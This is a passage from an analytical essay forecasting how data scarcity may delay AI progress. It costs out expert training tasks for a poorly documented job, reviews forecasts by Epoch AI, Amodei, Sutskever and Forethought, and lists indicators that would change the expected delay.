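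The best recent data-efficiency results are hard to use in a forecast. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that models trained on 100 million tokens matched performance that would normally take a billion. It averaged the predictions of several models with 18 billion parameters in total, or 180 parameters per token. At that ratio, training on the web's 100 trillion usable tokens would require 18 quadrillion parameters.

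Progress by companies that are catching up is also a poor guide. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, but companies that are behind can train on a stronger model's output, which the leader can't do.

### An occupation with little written record

Suppose the goal is to forecast when a model will be able to do an airline crew scheduler's job. Web pages describe the job, but few show a scheduler handling a storm from start to finish. More compute can't replace the missing examples, so the forecast depends mainly on how many training tasks experts must create.

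Each accepted task in the earlier costing took 22.5 hours of expert time and cost $3,375. The table assumes a supplier can find 50 suitable schedulers to work on the tasks full time.

| Tasks needed | Cost | Time with 50 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | $1 million | Under a month |
| 3,000 | $10 million | 8 months |
| 30,000 | $101 million | 7 years |

Nobody knows which row is right. If the industry employs 5,000 schedulers at $80,000 a year, an AI company that could earn a tenth of their wages would make $40 million a year. At that rate, 3,000 tasks would pay for themselves in about three months and 30,000 in two and a half years. Finding more experts would shorten the wait, though there may not be many more to hire. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, whose company builds reinforcement-learning environments, says a shortage of human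 expertise holds up the work, and companies that try to go too fast will "just produce slop".

Engineers' time also matters. Each environment takes one engineer about a week, according to an account by the supplier Mechanize cited in *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026). If 20 scheduling tasks share an environment, 30,000 tasks need 1,500 engineer-weeks, or about 30 engineers for a year.

Recording people at work might be quicker. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people per job could record their screens and surroundings, providing about 300 years of experience in four months. Paying them an extra $20 an hour would cost about $13 million per job. But Transformer reports that such recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods.

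A tenfold improvement in data efficiency would save far more time here than for general text, because it would cut seven years to eight months. The effect on the whole economy is larger still. Data for 1,000 occupations would cost $10 billion at $10 million each, but $100 billion at $100 million each, which is as much as Will DePue expects AI companies to spend on data in 2030.

### Forecasts from 2023 and 2024

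In 2024, Villalobos of Epoch AI and his colleagues concluded that the industry would probably overcome the shortage of public human text. They expected the solution to come mainly from model-written data, transfer from other kinds of data such as images, and steady gains in efficiency. Villalobos was less hopeful about specialised scientific data. In a December 2024 Nature feature by Nicola Jones, he said it was unclear how useful such data would be to language models.

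The best objection is that the paper doesn't estimate how much the remedies would contribute and describes its own arguments as mostly qualitative. Its conclusion has also held up better than its ranking of the remedies. The paper judged better data selection unpromising because the gains tended to be modest, but if the later analyses of data progress are right, it was one of the most useful methods available.

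In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that a lack of data would stall scaling at 10 per cent, according to Villalobos and colleagues. That year he told Patel, in *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that the world has many sources of data and developers have many ways to generate more. He declined to give details, so outsiders can't check his reasoning, and he had a commercial interest in sounding confident. Continued progress since then is only weak evidence that he was right. If a coming stall had a 50 per cent chance of appearing by now, its absence should lower a 10 per cent estimate to about 5 per cent.

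**Ilya Sutskever**, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in December 2024 that pretraining in its current form would "unquestionably end", because compute keeps growing while "we have but one internet", as Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports. He compared data to fossil fuel and said the world had reached "peak data". He proposed agents, synthetic data and more computation while a model answers as alternatives, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"*, and did not predict that AI progress would end.

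Training doesn't use text up, and better filters have greatly increased the amount worth using, so the comparison with fuel is misleading. Sutskever partly acknowledged this in November 2025, when he told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that Google seemed to have found a way to get more from pretraining. He still called data finite, and said developers reportedly now spent more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining.

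He also said in that interview that models generalise much worse than people, and compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Another student who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. If models need that much practice for every job, the bottom row of the scheduler table is the realistic one.

### Forethought's analysis

In a September 2026 essay, Forethought asks whether a lack of data could prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress keeps accelerating. It focuses on an explosion driven by better software, with a roughly fixed stock of chips. The quantity of data matters little in that case, because better software achieves the same capability with less compute and less data. Forethought considers two other obstacles more serious.

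The first is the **human-quality ceiling**, the best data that developers can easily get from experts or from things experts have built. Developers have mostly improved their data by moving closer to this ceiling. For example, OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Once models are better than the experts, developers have no better human examples to collect. A model would then have to think for a long time to produce a solution better than any it had learned from, and its successor could train on that solution. This method can work because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and experts already write tasks that they can grade but not solve. However, it is slower and takes more compute than copying an expert.

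New techniques create the other obstacle, which Forethought calls a **paradigm tax**. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. If an AI system invented a replacement, no such record would exist. A few papers on the new design would not be enough, because language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes, by Forethought's estimate. The system would have to write a large and varied set of examples, or learn more efficiently.

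Forethought expects these obstacles to slow every step by a similar proportion. If the first step would have taken four months and the next one month, the first might instead take six months and the next six weeks, so progress would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long.

That conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If it grew as research moved further from the human record, so that the second step took six times as long as expected, both steps would take six months and the acceleration would disappear. One reader suggested that judging which research to pursue may itself require learning from very few examples, in which case models would need human-like data efficiency before an explosion could begin. Progress could also stop accelerating if most software improvements depend on growing compute. The essay acknowledges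 this possibility and classifies it as a compute bottleneck, but Gundlach and colleagues' findings make it more likely.

Reed objects that, outside AI research, the relevant data for most jobs doesn't exist, so he argues that learning more efficiently from data won't help. He gives the example of the board game Dominion. Claude can write convincing strategy advice because the web is full of it, but isn't great at playing. He thinks models will learn many skills only by being used in the economy, where customers' choices show what works.

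Forethought replies that a learning method can transfer even when a trained model doesn't. The method behind AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, although a model trained on one can't play the other. If a method learned as efficiently as a person does, a few months of recordings might be enough for most jobs. This answers Reed's objection for work that someone can record, but it doesn't help when results take years to appear.

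Companies might also refuse to share their records. Forethought suggests that an AI company could train a separate model for each business and promise not to use it elsewhere. It also describes how selling to a common buyer could fail. In its example, three sandwich companies earn $1 each. If two sell their data, the industry earns $5, but the company that held out gets $4 of it. If all three sell, they share $9, so at least one gets $3 or less and would do better by holding out. Each company can have a reason to refuse, even though all three would gain from selling together.

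### How the forecasts compare with 2025 and 2026

Progress has not stalled overall. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, capabilities on leading benchmarks accelerated that year, and much of the gain came from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Progress continued in 2026, while the size of disclosed pretraining datasets levelled off. This fits Epoch AI's and Amodei's forecasts, as well as Sutskever's prediction that developers would turn to other methods. It hardly tests Forethought's forecast, which is mostly about what happens after AI can match human AI researchers.

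Differences between fields are more informative. Reed notes that coding has improved faster than other work. Programs can check the results, and code is a record of the work. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* adds that each further task is becoming more expensive to solve. A forecaster would expect this pattern if coverage were the main constraint, although code also attracts more investment than most fields.

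For general text, a delay of a few months by 2030 is a reasonable central forecast. Delays of several years are plausible for poorly documented work, and their length depends mostly on how well models transfer skills from one job to another.

### What would change the forecast

| Indicator | Would lengthen the expected delay | Would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to good web text | Sites close more of it and courts make developers delete old copies | Joint licences reopen blocked sites |
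| Data efficiency at scale | Gains disappear in runs on a trillion distinct tokens | A fivefold gain survives at an affordable compute cost |
| Expert tasks needed for each new job | Stay the same or rise | Fall with each successive job |
| Records of companies still in business | Most owners refuse to share them | Separate models for each customer become common |
| Fields where models have passed the best people | Progress slows at that point | Progress continues at the same pace |

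Access to web text has already worsened. According to Nature, Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that sites restricted less than 3 per cent of the tokens in the best and most-used web text in 2023, and 20 to 33 per cent in 2024. Many of these restrictions are only requests, but if developers lost a third of the effective stock completely, the central estimate of the delay for 2030 would rise from about three months to about five.

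The number of tasks needed for each new job could change the forecast far more. A developer could measure this number by training a model on tasks from several office jobs, then counting how many further tasks it needs to reach a fixed standard in a job it wasn't trained on. If the count fell from 30,000 to 3,000 after ten jobs, the scheduler forecast would shrink from years to months. The test should use work from real employers, because a model can improve on a supplier's simulated tasks without getting better at the job.
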